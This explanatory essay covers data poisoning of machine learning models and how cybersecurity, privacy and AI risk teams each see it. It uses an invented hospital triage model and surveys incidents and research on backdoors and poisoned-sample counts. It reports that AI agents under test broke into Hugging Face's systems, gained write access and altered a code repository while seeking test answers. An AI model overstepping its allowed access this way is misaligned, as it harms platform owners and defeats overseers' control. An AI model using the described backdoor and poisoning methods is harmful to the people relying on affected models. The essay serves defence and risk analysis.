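# How a cyber attack can poison a machine learning model, and how to manage cybersecurity, privacy and AI risk together

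## What cybersecurity, privacy and AI risk each cover, and where they meet

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of the examples a machine learning model learns from, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. An attacker can poison a model by breaking into the systems that hold its examples, and those systems often hold personal data as well. One break-in may therefore concern the groups responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity, for privacy and for what its models do. These groups define harm differently, and each can deal with its own part of the event and miss the rest.

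### How a model learns from examples

Take an invented hospital group that wants to sort messages from patients by urgency. Nurses have read past messages and marked each one urgent or routine. A message together with its mark, called a label, is one training example. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, the weights, which determine its output. During training, a program feeds each message to the model, compares the model's answer with the nurse's label, and shifts the weights slightly so that the answer comes closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole set. In symbols, training looks for weights $w$ that make the average error small:

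$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a message, $y_i$ is its label, $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $\ell$ measures how far the answer is from the label. The formula treats true and false labels the same way, so anyone who can change some of the $y_i$ can change which weights fit best.

Every month, the hospital group trains an existing language model further on 100,000 of its own messages, a step called fine-tuning. The training pipeline is the chain of systems that turns raw messages into a working model. It covers collection, storage, labelling, preparation (cleaning and formatting), training, testing and release. After release, the model sorts new messages, and some of those are stored and used as training data in a later month. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, includes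 the same loop in its general picture of an AI system, with periodic fine-tuning on data from daily operation. The term "training data" therefore covers the messages, their labels, any feedback that people give on the model's answers, and whatever else the group keeps for later fine-tuning.

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, so a security tool can flag a changed line of code. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that a poisoned training example leaves no such line to flag. Its influence is spread through the model's weights, and the finished model may show no obvious sign of it.

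### What each field protects

Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read them, integrity means nobody has changed them without authority, and availability means they work when needed. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes an AI system as secure if it can maintain all three through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. For a model, confidentiality covers the weights, the training data, and what users type in and get back. Integrity covers the weights, the training data and the machines that do the training. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three, because outages cost money immediately and a detailed framework already exists for defending against weight theft. They focus on the largest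 AI developers, and their evidence is mostly the lack of an equivalent framework for integrity, so the ranking may not hold for a hospital.

A ransomware attack on a payroll server can concern cybersecurity alone. Suppose criminals encrypt the machine that runs a company's payroll software and demand money for the key. If the staff records are on another machine that the attackers have not read or damaged, and the finance office pays everyone on time by hand, the company has lost the use of a system but no personal data has been harmed. If the records were on the locked server, or if people went unpaid, the case would also concern the privacy officer.

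NIST (2025), in the public draft of version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, describes privacy events as problems that people could experience from what a system does with data, at any point from collection to disposal. These problems range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, economic loss and physical harm, and they can arise without an intruder or a broken law. NIST gives the example of "smart" electricity meters, which record household consumption in enough detail that they can reveal what people do at home. The meters worked as intended, but people could still feel watched, even if the utility obeyed the law and encrypted every reading. The draft separates privacy risk from compliance risk because an organisation may follow every rule that applies to it and still cause people problems with their data.

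AI risk is harder to define. NIST's AI framework defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. It defines risk as a combined measure of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The harm can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, and the people harmed need not be users of the system. In the hospital, nurses use the model, but its mistakes affect patients. The framework also lists "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, so its view of AI risk includes much of cybersecurity and privacy. Defining AI risk more narrowly, as the risk of harm from what a model does, is more useful for working out who would notice which problems. NIST may change this scope itself. *AI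 Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the web edition of the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, carries a notice that a revision is in progress.

AI risk in the narrow sense includes harm that a model does without an attacker or a privacy problem. If the hospital group had trained its model on messages from adults and then used it in a children's clinic, the model might rank a newborn's fever as routine, even though no one had tampered with the data or weights or seen information they shouldn't have. NIST lists poor performance on data and settings beyond a model's training as a source of risk in its own right. Vassilev and colleagues exclude this kind of inaccuracy from their taxonomy because it arises without an adversary.

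### Overlap, cascade and trade-off

The fields overlap where they are concerned with the same asset, such as the hospital's store of patient messages. The security team has to keep outsiders from reading or changing the messages, the privacy officer is concerned with who reads them and for what purpose, and the people who build the model need the labels to be right. NIST's AI framework gives similar examples, including privacy concerns about training data and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of training and output data. Overlap is convenient because one measure, such as cutting the number of accounts that can open the store, serves all three fields.

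In a cascade, one harm causes another. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case from industrial plants, where operators use machine learning to detect attacks on control systems. A plant's normal readings drift over the years, so the operators retrain the detector on recent data. During the retraining period, an attacker can imitate the signals that a corrupted sensor would give. The detector learns to accept those signals as normal, so it raises no alarm when the real attack comes. The first breach, of integrity, produces a faulty model, which then allows a second, worse breach. A security team that investigated only the later attack would find a detector that appeared to work, with no explanation for why it had failed to raise an alarm.

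A control for one risk can make another worse. If the hospital group wants to avoid training on real messages, it could generate artificial ones under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the result. NIST's draft Privacy Framework describes a similar case, in which synthetic data can protect the originals but the process that generates them may skew distributions and introduce biases that carry through to later uses. The artificial messages are likely to leave out a rare emergency that appears in only a handful of real ones. NIST's AI framework also warns that privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. It says the right balance depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and gives no formula for finding it.

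### Data poisoning and its three aims

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The definition should also include deleting examples, because a model trained without examples of a certain kind of emergency will not learn to recognise it. A poisoned record is an example that an attacker has planted or altered. Their taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal.

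One aim of poisoning is to degrade the model's overall performance until people stop using it. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers produced spam that contained long runs of words common in legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate those words with spam and began to block mail that people wanted. Attacks of this kind may require corrupting a large share of the training data if the attacker only flips labels, and they tend to be easy to notice because the usual measures of performance drop sharply.

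Another aim is to make the model err on chosen cases without changing how it handles the rest. These cases may be a few individual inputs or a group of inputs that share some feature, which the taxonomy calls a subpopulation. Such an attack is easy for someone who controls the labels, and the number of poisoned records needed grows with the size of the subpopulation.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues name BadNets, which appeared in 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and afterwards it misread any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.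 Unlike other poisoning, a backdoor also requires somebody to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use.

Attackers do not always control the labels. Someone who submits files to a malware-scanning service chooses their contents, but the service's own tools label them as malicious or not. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label". In the hospital, an attacker who could only send messages for honest nurses to mark would face the same restriction, and would find poisoning the model harder than an intruder inside the database would.

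Banerjee and Aarne instead distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage roughly corresponds to general degradation. Subversion includes both backdoors and behaviour that needs no trigger, such as a political slant across all of a model's answers.

Now the attack on the hospital. An intruder gains write access to the message store, meaning the ability to change its contents as well as read them, and alters 250 of the month's 100,000 messages so that certain urgent messages will rank as routine. To make this concrete, say that 400 of the messages come from patients who take blood-thinning drugs and report bleeding, and that nurses marked all 400 urgent. The intruder changes 250 of these labels to "routine". That is 0.25% of the month's data but 62.5% of the messages of this kind. If the model treats the 400 as alike, and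 if $p$ is the probability that it assigns to "routine", then with the usual logarithmic measure of error their contribution to the total is

$$-250\ln p \;-\; 150\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 250/400 = 0.625$. The model does best, by the only standard that training applies, when it calls such a message routine. A real language model would not treat the messages as identical, and what it had learned from other urgent messages would pull the other way, so the sum shows the direction of the effect and says little about its strength. The attack is of the targeted kind, aimed at a subpopulation. It is no backdoor, because patients write the messages themselves and the intruder adds nothing to them.

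### What poisoning is not

An attacker can also change the model's weights without touching the data, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. They find it mostly in supply chains, where a supplier's model arrives already altered, and in federated learning, where many participants train a model jointly and one of them can send in malicious updates. The two attacks can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs. If someone has altered the hospital's released model, the group can fix it by retraining on the same messages, provided that the language model it started from is sound. If the messages are poisoned, retraining on them reproduces the fault.

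Prompt injection hides instructions in what a finished model reads. Vassilev et al. and Kiribuchi et al. both list it separately from poisoning. Suppose the hospital used a chatbot to summarise messages, and one message contained an instruction to leave out the symptoms. The chatbot might follow it, but its weights would not change, and it would summarise the next message normally. The distinction is less clear when operational data is reused for training. If the hospital stores that message and fine-tunes the chatbot on it the following month, the message becomes training data and may do a different kind of harm by changing the weights.

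Training data can also be wrong without an attack. A tired nurse marks an urgent message as routine, or a clinic changes its guidelines and the old labels stay in the store. Training treats these labels exactly as it treats the intruder's, so either can make a model go wrong in the same way. Poisoning differs from bad data in intent, which is not visible in a single record but may show in the pattern of wrong labels. Honest mistakes will often be scattered, whereas the intruder's 250 changes all fall on one kind of message and shift its label in the same direction. Even this pattern does not prove intent, since a single nurse who had misread a guideline would leave a similar one.

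### The hospital case as each field would see it alone

A security team would see unauthorised write access to a database. It would look for how the attacker got in, close the account, restore the 250 labels from a backup and, quite possibly, declare the incident over. But the model that the group released in the meantime would still have weights learned from the altered labels. Guidance for security teams has begun to address this problem. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, tells practitioners to maintain the quality and integrity of data, and warns that vulnerabilities in AI systems tend to be harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those in other computer systems. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so a team that followed it closely might well find the faulty model,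 but someone else would still have to work out which patients had waited too long.

The privacy officer would be most concerned that an intruder who could change 250 messages could probably read all 100,000. The officer would work out whose health details were exposed and whom to tell, and might ask whether patients ever knew that their messages were training a model, which was an open question even before the attack. The false labels would also matter, because NIST's draft includes loss of integrity among the events that cause privacy problems. NIST's definition is broad enough to cover a patient who first writes to the hospital the following month, reports bleeding, and waits a day for an answer, since she was harmed by the processing of her message. But she would not appear on a list of the people whose records the intruder reached.

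The team that runs the model would notice the least at first. Messages of the affected kind make up 0.4% of the total, so even if the model got all of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for normal monthly variation. If a nurse complained that reports of bleeding kept appearing at the bottom of the queue, the team would reasonably suspect careless labelling or a change in how patients write, and the natural fix for either is to retrain the model. If no one had told them about the break-in, they would retrain it on the stored messages, including the 250 that the intruder altered.

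## Tracing the routes from an intrusion to the training data

To change the model, the hospital's intruder needed both access to the network and an account that could edit the message store. The false labels then had to stay in the store until the monthly training run read them, and the group had to release the resulting model. If any of these steps had failed, the hospital might still have had a security incident and a privacy breach, but it would not have used a poisoned model on patients.

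### From entry to release

An intruder can first get in through an employee's laptop, an unpatched server, a malicious software package, or an uploaded file that a machine opens automatically. This initial access seldom includes permission to change training data, so the intruder looks for credentials: passwords, access keys and tokens (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password). Programs use credentials to reach one another, so copies accumulate in configuration files, logs and the memory of running machines. The intruder needs only one credential that gives write access to some stage of the training pipeline.

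A change to the data then has to stay in place until a training run reads it. The hospital's staff have about four weeks to notice a false label if the intruder plants it the day after a run, but only a few hours if it is planted the night before the next one. Finally, the model has to pass the group's tests and go into use. This may be the easiest step, since errors on 0.4% of messages barely change the overall accuracy.

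An analyst can trace these routes by working backwards from the released model. The analyst first lists everything the last training run read: the messages, labels, scripts, software packages and starting weights. For each item, the analyst lists the people and programs that can change it, then finds out where their credentials are kept and who can read those places. This continues until the analyst reaches something an outsider can access.

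In the hospital, the training run might read labels from a database that the nurses' labelling tool can write to. The tool's password is in a configuration file, and an outside contractor can open an error log that contains a copy of that file. The contractor's laptop is therefore on a route to the model, although nobody gave the contractor access to training data. A list of official permissions would not show this route. Tracing backwards is also incomplete, because it misses any credential that nobody remembers creating.

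### What write access allows at each stage

The raw store holds the messages before anyone has labelled them. An intruder there can add, reword or delete messages, but honest nurses still choose the labels, so the attack is clean-label unless the intruder can also reach the labels. Deleting messages can still harm the model. If most of the messages about bleeding disappear before the nurses see them, the model learns little about bleeding, even though every remaining label is correct. Organisations often keep raw data for years and train several models on it, so a single change can affect many models over a long time. The raw store probably also holds more personal data than any other stage.

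An intruder with write access to the labels can do a lot of damage with a very small change. If the hospital's database stores "urgent" or "routine" as a single bit, falsifying the 250 labels changes about 31 bytes. The messages stay the same, so a person reading them will find nothing odd unless they also check each label against its message.

An intruder who can edit the preparation code might add a rule that drops certain messages or swaps their labels during the run. The stored data would still be correct, so comparing it with last month's backup would show no difference. However, programmers usually keep a history of code changes and often review one another's work, which fewer organisations do for labels. An attacker can avoid both checks by altering a software package that the code relies on, since most teams install such packages without reading them.

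An intruder who can replace a model's saved weights, the files that hold the trained model, does not need to wait for a training run. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. The change has to survive only until the next release. Some file formats for saved models can also contain code that runs when a machine loads the file, so write access to weights in those formats can give an intruder a way into every machine that loads them.

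User feedback becomes training data when a system learns from corrections. If the hospital records each time a nurse moves a message up or down the queue, an intruder with access to those records could enter corrections under any nurse's name. But an attacker may not need to break in. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Any account holder can report messages this way.

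### What an intruder can do that a stranger on the web cannot

An attacker who poisons a public web page has to hope that a developer's crawler collects it and that the developer's filters keep it. The attacker cannot edit other people's pages or delete them from the collection, and usually cannot find out whether the poisoned page got in.

An intruder inside the pipeline can read the filters, write records that will pass them, and test those records before planting them. The intruder can also change records that people already trust. In the hospital, a two-year-old message with a nurse's name, a date and a reviewer's approval will attract less suspicion than one that arrived yesterday, and an intruder can change its label without altering any of those details. The intruder can also look up the date of the next training run and act just before it.

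The intruder may also be able to edit the evidence. If the log of changes is in the same system as the data, an intruder using an account with enough rights can delete entries. If the hospital keeps its hashes (short values that change when a file changes) in the same folder as its files, an intruder can alter a file and replace the old hash with a new one.

But breaking in is a crime that leaves traces on somebody else's machines, and the owner can remove the intruder before the training run. A person who edits a web page risks very little and might reach several developers at once. A company that trains on the open web has to consider both kinds of attacker. The hospital trains on its own messages, so it should worry mostly about intruders and insiders, and less about what people send in.

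### A data platform: Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that people upload and download, so many training pipelines depend on it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset. The company's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, so publishing the dataset was enough to get a server to open it.

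Hugging Face published a fuller technical report eleven days later, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes two weaknesses in the software that loads datasets. One exposed the contents of a server's files, including credentials and the source code of the processing program. The other let a dataset run code on the server. The agents used credentials to get further in. A poisoner might have found the source code just as useful, because it shows how the server handles the data it receives.

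OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work together) in under 13 hours.

The agents had write access as well as read access. Before they got into the company's servers, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. An edit made with one of those credentials would look like the account owner's work. The agents also wrote to public datasets, which they used to pass commands and to store private data they had copied. On 13 July they changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, proposed the change for merging, and triggered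 the automated process that runs on such proposals. OpenAI reports that the change was never merged or released and never reached a production system.

In the July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and published packages were clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces, which are applications that users host on the platform, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. How much weight that second finding can bear depends on whether the available logs and earlier copies would have shown any tampering.

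The summary that Schneier on Security reprints says the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test they were taking, and affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a secondary account, adds that the company found no database writes from the machines it examined. It also warns against reading too much into such findings, because the agents obtained write permissions and a search of certain machines and logs cannot show what happened elsewhere.

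The confirmed loss of customer data therefore looks small, and nobody has confirmed any change to training data or weights that other people use. But the agents had no reason to make such a change, because they were looking for the answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The case shows how far an intruder can get through a dataset, but it is much weaker evidence of what someone trying to poison a popular dataset would have done with the same access.

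### A data supplier: Mercor, March 2026

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies. When Mercor confirmed a breach, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An intruder who could alter Mercor's training data might affect several developers' models without breaking into the developers' own systems.

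The attackers came through LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI models. According to *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a criminal group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, on 19 March. The group then appears to have used credentials stolen through Trivy to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that these were available for only about 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK still counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations, but stressed that exposure does not prove a break-in.

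TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor has confirmed the breach and its connection with LiteLLM. Nolan reports that Mercor also acknowledged that the breach may have exposed company and user data. A Meta spokesman confirmed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to a news report that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces.

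How much data the attackers took, and whose, is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered data for auction, according to *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, but criminals have an obvious reason to exaggerate what they are selling. The Next Web (2026) reported that one lawsuit alleges the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By late April there were at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). That page, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. Some of the suits also object to how Mercor collected and shared this material, which would be a privacy problem even without the breach. Mercor disputes the claims and called them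 "speculative".

The reporting describes only copied data. This is weak evidence that the attackers altered none, since the lawsuits, the auction and the press coverage all concern the stolen data. To find out whether its training data had changed, a customer would have to compare what Mercor delivered with a copy from before the breach.

### Shared software: LiteLLM, October 2026

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the LiteLLM project tightened its release process after March by signing its packages, releasing them through a private repository, and allowing only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. But in the week of the second attack, the team had temporarily widened the release rights so that two engineers could send out daily fixes.

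*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company accidentally published a configuration file in May that contained the master key to an internal tool. The file was taken down, but nobody revoked the key, so it still worked in October for anyone who had kept a copy. An attacker used it to get into the tool and take a token that gave control over all of the project's code repositories. The day after the attack, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* (Help Net Security, 2026) quoted LiteLLM's first explanation, which was that it suspected a recently patched vulnerability. Someone who traced the route from that account would have patched the software without revoking the key.

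On 21 October the attacker used three engineers' accounts to publish a malicious version. One account changed the release process and started a release, another approved it, and the third deleted the records of what had happened. The rule that a second person must approve a release did not stop the attacker, who controlled both accounts. The altered process fetched its code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, then signed the result as usual. The signature did not help because it shows only that a package came out of the release process, which the attacker controlled.

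The malicious version stayed on the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, for less than two hours. Martin reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims may be much lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

The malware stole cloud credentials, keys, saved browser logins and browsing history, so it threatened the privacy of developers as well as the security of their employers. It ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Most machine learning teams write their training code in Python, so the affected machines would include many used for training. The malware could also load tools for running further code. The attacker could have used these tools and the stolen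 credentials to change data or weights wherever the credentials allowed it. Nobody has reported such a change. About four and a half hours after the release, someone was using stolen Amazon credentials to check which of Amazon's AI models the accounts could use. Wiz considers this typical of criminals who run AI services at the victim's expense.

### An exposed storage key: Microsoft, 2020 to 2023

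In an older case, an attacker would not have needed to break in. Microsoft researchers had published image recognition models with a public download link, but the access key in the link opened the whole storage account. In September 2023 Wiz reported that the account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

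The key also allowed whoever held it to overwrite and delete files. From July 2020 until Microsoft revoked the key in June 2023, anyone who noticed this could have replaced the models that other people were downloading. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have put malicious code into them. One public link gave an attacker entry, credentials and write access to saved weights. Tracing backwards can miss a route like this, because Microsoft's storage service kept no central list of such keys for an administrator to check.

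Microsoft confirmed the exposure and said it involved no customer data. Its own employees lost privacy because strangers could have read their messages, though nobody has shown that anyone except Wiz did. There is no report that anyone changed the models. After three years of exposure, the convincing way to confirm that they were unchanged would be to compare the files with copies from before July 2020, or with hashes the researchers had kept somewhere else.

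### An insider: ByteDance, 2024

An insider already has entry and credentials, and may also have write access. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million at the time).

Online posts claimed that he had disrupted a cluster of 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that the posts contained exaggerations and that its commercial products, including its large language models, were unaffected. The company's statement is an employer's accusation, and it did not explain what he had changed. Some of the posts alleged that he had tampered with code and model files. If that is true, the sabotage was carried out through the preparation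 code or the saved weights, without any poisoned data. No one has suggested that personal data leaked.

ByteDance's case is the only one of the five in which the victim says someone deliberately damaged a model's training. It is also the only one in which the suspect worked for the victim. That may be a coincidence, but an insider has less need to look around for something valuable to steal and knows better which small change would do harm.

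### Rare, or unseen?

As of late October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which an intruder altered training data and the resulting model went into use. But well-documented attacks have reached a data platform, a data supplier and software that AI developers share, and in several cases the attackers had write access. Researchers have separately shown in experiments that poisoning works.

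The simplest reading is that such attacks are rare. Hugging Face looked for tampering with the help of outside forensic specialists, and the only known alteration to its code did not reach a release. After LiteLLM's attacker obtained cloud credentials, the first observed use of them was to look for AI services to run at someone else's expense. If many intruders wanted to poison models, one of them would probably have made a mistake by now and left evidence.

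The other possible explanation is that poisoning happens but goes unnoticed. Theft tends to come to light because thieves have to use or sell what they took. Lapsus$ advertised its auction, and use of a stolen cloud account shows up on a bill. A poisoner gains nothing from publicity, and the damage looks like an ordinary model error. Investigators may also stop too early. Many try to learn how the attackers got in and what data they took, which they can do without comparing this month's labels with last month's.

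A small calculation gives an idea of how much the silence proves. Suppose that $N$ successful poisonings have taken place, and that each has the same independent chance $q$ of coming to light and being confirmed in public. The probability that the public has heard of none is

$$(1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is 5%, this is about 60% for ten cases and about 8% for fifty, so ten hidden cases would be quite compatible with the record, while fifty would be surprising. If $q$ is only 1%, there is a 61% chance that even with fifty hidden cases, none of them would appear in the record. Nobody knows $q$, but it is surely higher for clumsy attacks that ruin a model's performance than for a backdoor that the model's owner never triggers by accident.

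The record is therefore decent evidence against widespread, crude poisoning by criminals, but it provides almost no evidence about careful attacks on a few valuable models. For someone protecting a pipeline, the documented access matters more than the lack of confirmed poisoning, because an intruder with write access before a training run could have changed the data. The lack of known precedents is a poor reason to skip the comparison that would show whether they did.

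### Why poison a model instead of stealing from it?

Most intruders have little reason to poison a model. Someone who has broken into a hospital can copy 100,000 patient messages and demand money for them the same day, while poisoning the urgency model would take weeks to have any effect and might fail at several points. It's also hard to see what a criminal would gain when a patient who is bleeding waits too long for an answer. The attackers' behaviour in the Mercor and LiteLLM cases fits this pattern well.

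Attackers have a reason to poison a model when they profit from its mistakes. Gmail's spammers wanted their mail delivered, so a filter that had learned to accept spam was more useful to them than a copy of the filter's training data. A group that commits card fraud would benefit in the same way from corrupting the model a bank uses to stop suspicious payments. For the fraudsters, poisoning is a means to the theft, and they can wait a month for a model that will let their payments through.

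It also fails when the attacker doesn't want money. The ByteDance intern, if the accusation is true, damaged a project and had nothing to sell. States have gone to much greater lengths. Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010 and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and hid the change from the operators. In the SolarWinds attack, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, intruders inserted a backdoor into a company's software while it was being built. The backdoor was discovered in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected updates. Neither operation involved training data, but both show that some states will put effort into slow, hidden changes to systems that their targets trust. A rival's AI model could be such a system. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, a state might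 want to sabotage the model or to subvert it.

Credentials stolen by one intruder may later let another poison the training data. According to ITPro, CloudSEK warned that credentials from the March attack on LiteLLM could stay valid for weeks or months, until their owners revoked them. Thieves often sell credentials, and the buyer may have a different aim. If the hospital learned that a criminal had stolen a key to its message store and used it only to copy messages, it would still need to find out, before the next training run, whether the key allowed writing and whether anyone else had used it.

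## How much altered data it takes, and what it can do

An intruder who can edit the hospital's message store has to decide how many messages to change. Changing more should have a stronger effect, but staff are also more likely to notice. Experiments published since October 2025 indicate that a few hundred poisoned records can be enough for some backdoors, and that the number of records matters much more for these than their percentage of the training data, though the percentage still matters for other kinds of poisoning. Until recently, researchers usually described the amount needed as a percentage, which made the largest models look safest because even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant.

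### Why a few records can matter

Suppose an attacker plants $k$ messages in the hospital's data that all contain the same odd phrase and all carry the label "routine". No genuine message contains the phrase. Take a very simple model that has one weight for each phrase and adds up the weights to get a score. The training program goes through the messages one at a time and adjusts only the weights of the phrases it finds in each. A planted message raises the odd phrase's weight by $\eta(1-p)$, where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustments and $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to "routine". If the weight starts at zero, then after one pass through the data it is

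$$w = \eta\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

This formula does not include the total number of messages. Genuine messages don't contain the phrase, so they never adjust the weight, and it makes little difference whether there are ten thousand or ten million.

A common phrase like "I am bleeding" is harder to poison because it also appears in clean messages that nurses marked urgent. Each of those messages pushes the phrase's weight back toward urgent, so the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends largely on how often the clean data contradict it.

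Real language models use the same weights for many things instead of having a separate weight for each phrase, so a clean example can disturb an unrelated association. The simple model gives a reason to expect that the number of altered examples matters more than their share of the data, but experiments are needed to find out whether this is true of real models.

### Count or share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size of model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the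 usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They took an increase of 50 to mean that the backdoor worked. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 by the end of training for models of every size tested.

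The poisoned documents had an average of 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Dividing by the size of the training set gives their share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

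The share of altered data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution by clean text.

In a further test, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack had similar success rates after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever their share. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into a single training step, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because success depends on how many separate steps include poisoned examples.

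Their fine-tuning experiments are the closest to the hospital's situation. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor. At all three dataset sizes they tried, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest set of 100,000.

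For the GPT-3.5 results, they fitted a curve in which the success rate depends on the number of poisoned examples $k$ and the size of the dataset $n$:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{k}}, \qquad b \approx 0.9$$

On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so the curve can't be relied on beyond the range they tested. The learning rate had a much larger effect. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, which is the direction the simple model predicts.

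### Would 250 labels be enough at the hospital?

The hospital's intruder changed 250 of 100,000 labels, or 0.25%. That share is about 1,500 times the one that worked against the 13-billion-parameter model, and 250 is well over the 90 examples that were enough for GPT-3.5. But the experiments don't show that the hospital attack is bound to succeed, because they all used a trigger that was missing from the clean data. The hospital's intruder used no trigger, and the 150 correct labels on messages about bleeding contradict the false ones, as do urgent messages about other symptoms.

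For this attack, the 250 false labels should be compared with the 400 messages from patients on blood thinners who report bleeding. If there had been 4,000 such messages, the false labels would have affected 6.25% of them. A model that treated all 4,000 alike would give "routine" a probability of 0.0625 and still rank them as urgent. In both cases, the intruder would have altered 0.25% of the whole dataset. The hospital therefore can't judge the danger from the number of altered records or their share of the dataset, and has to examine what those records have in common.

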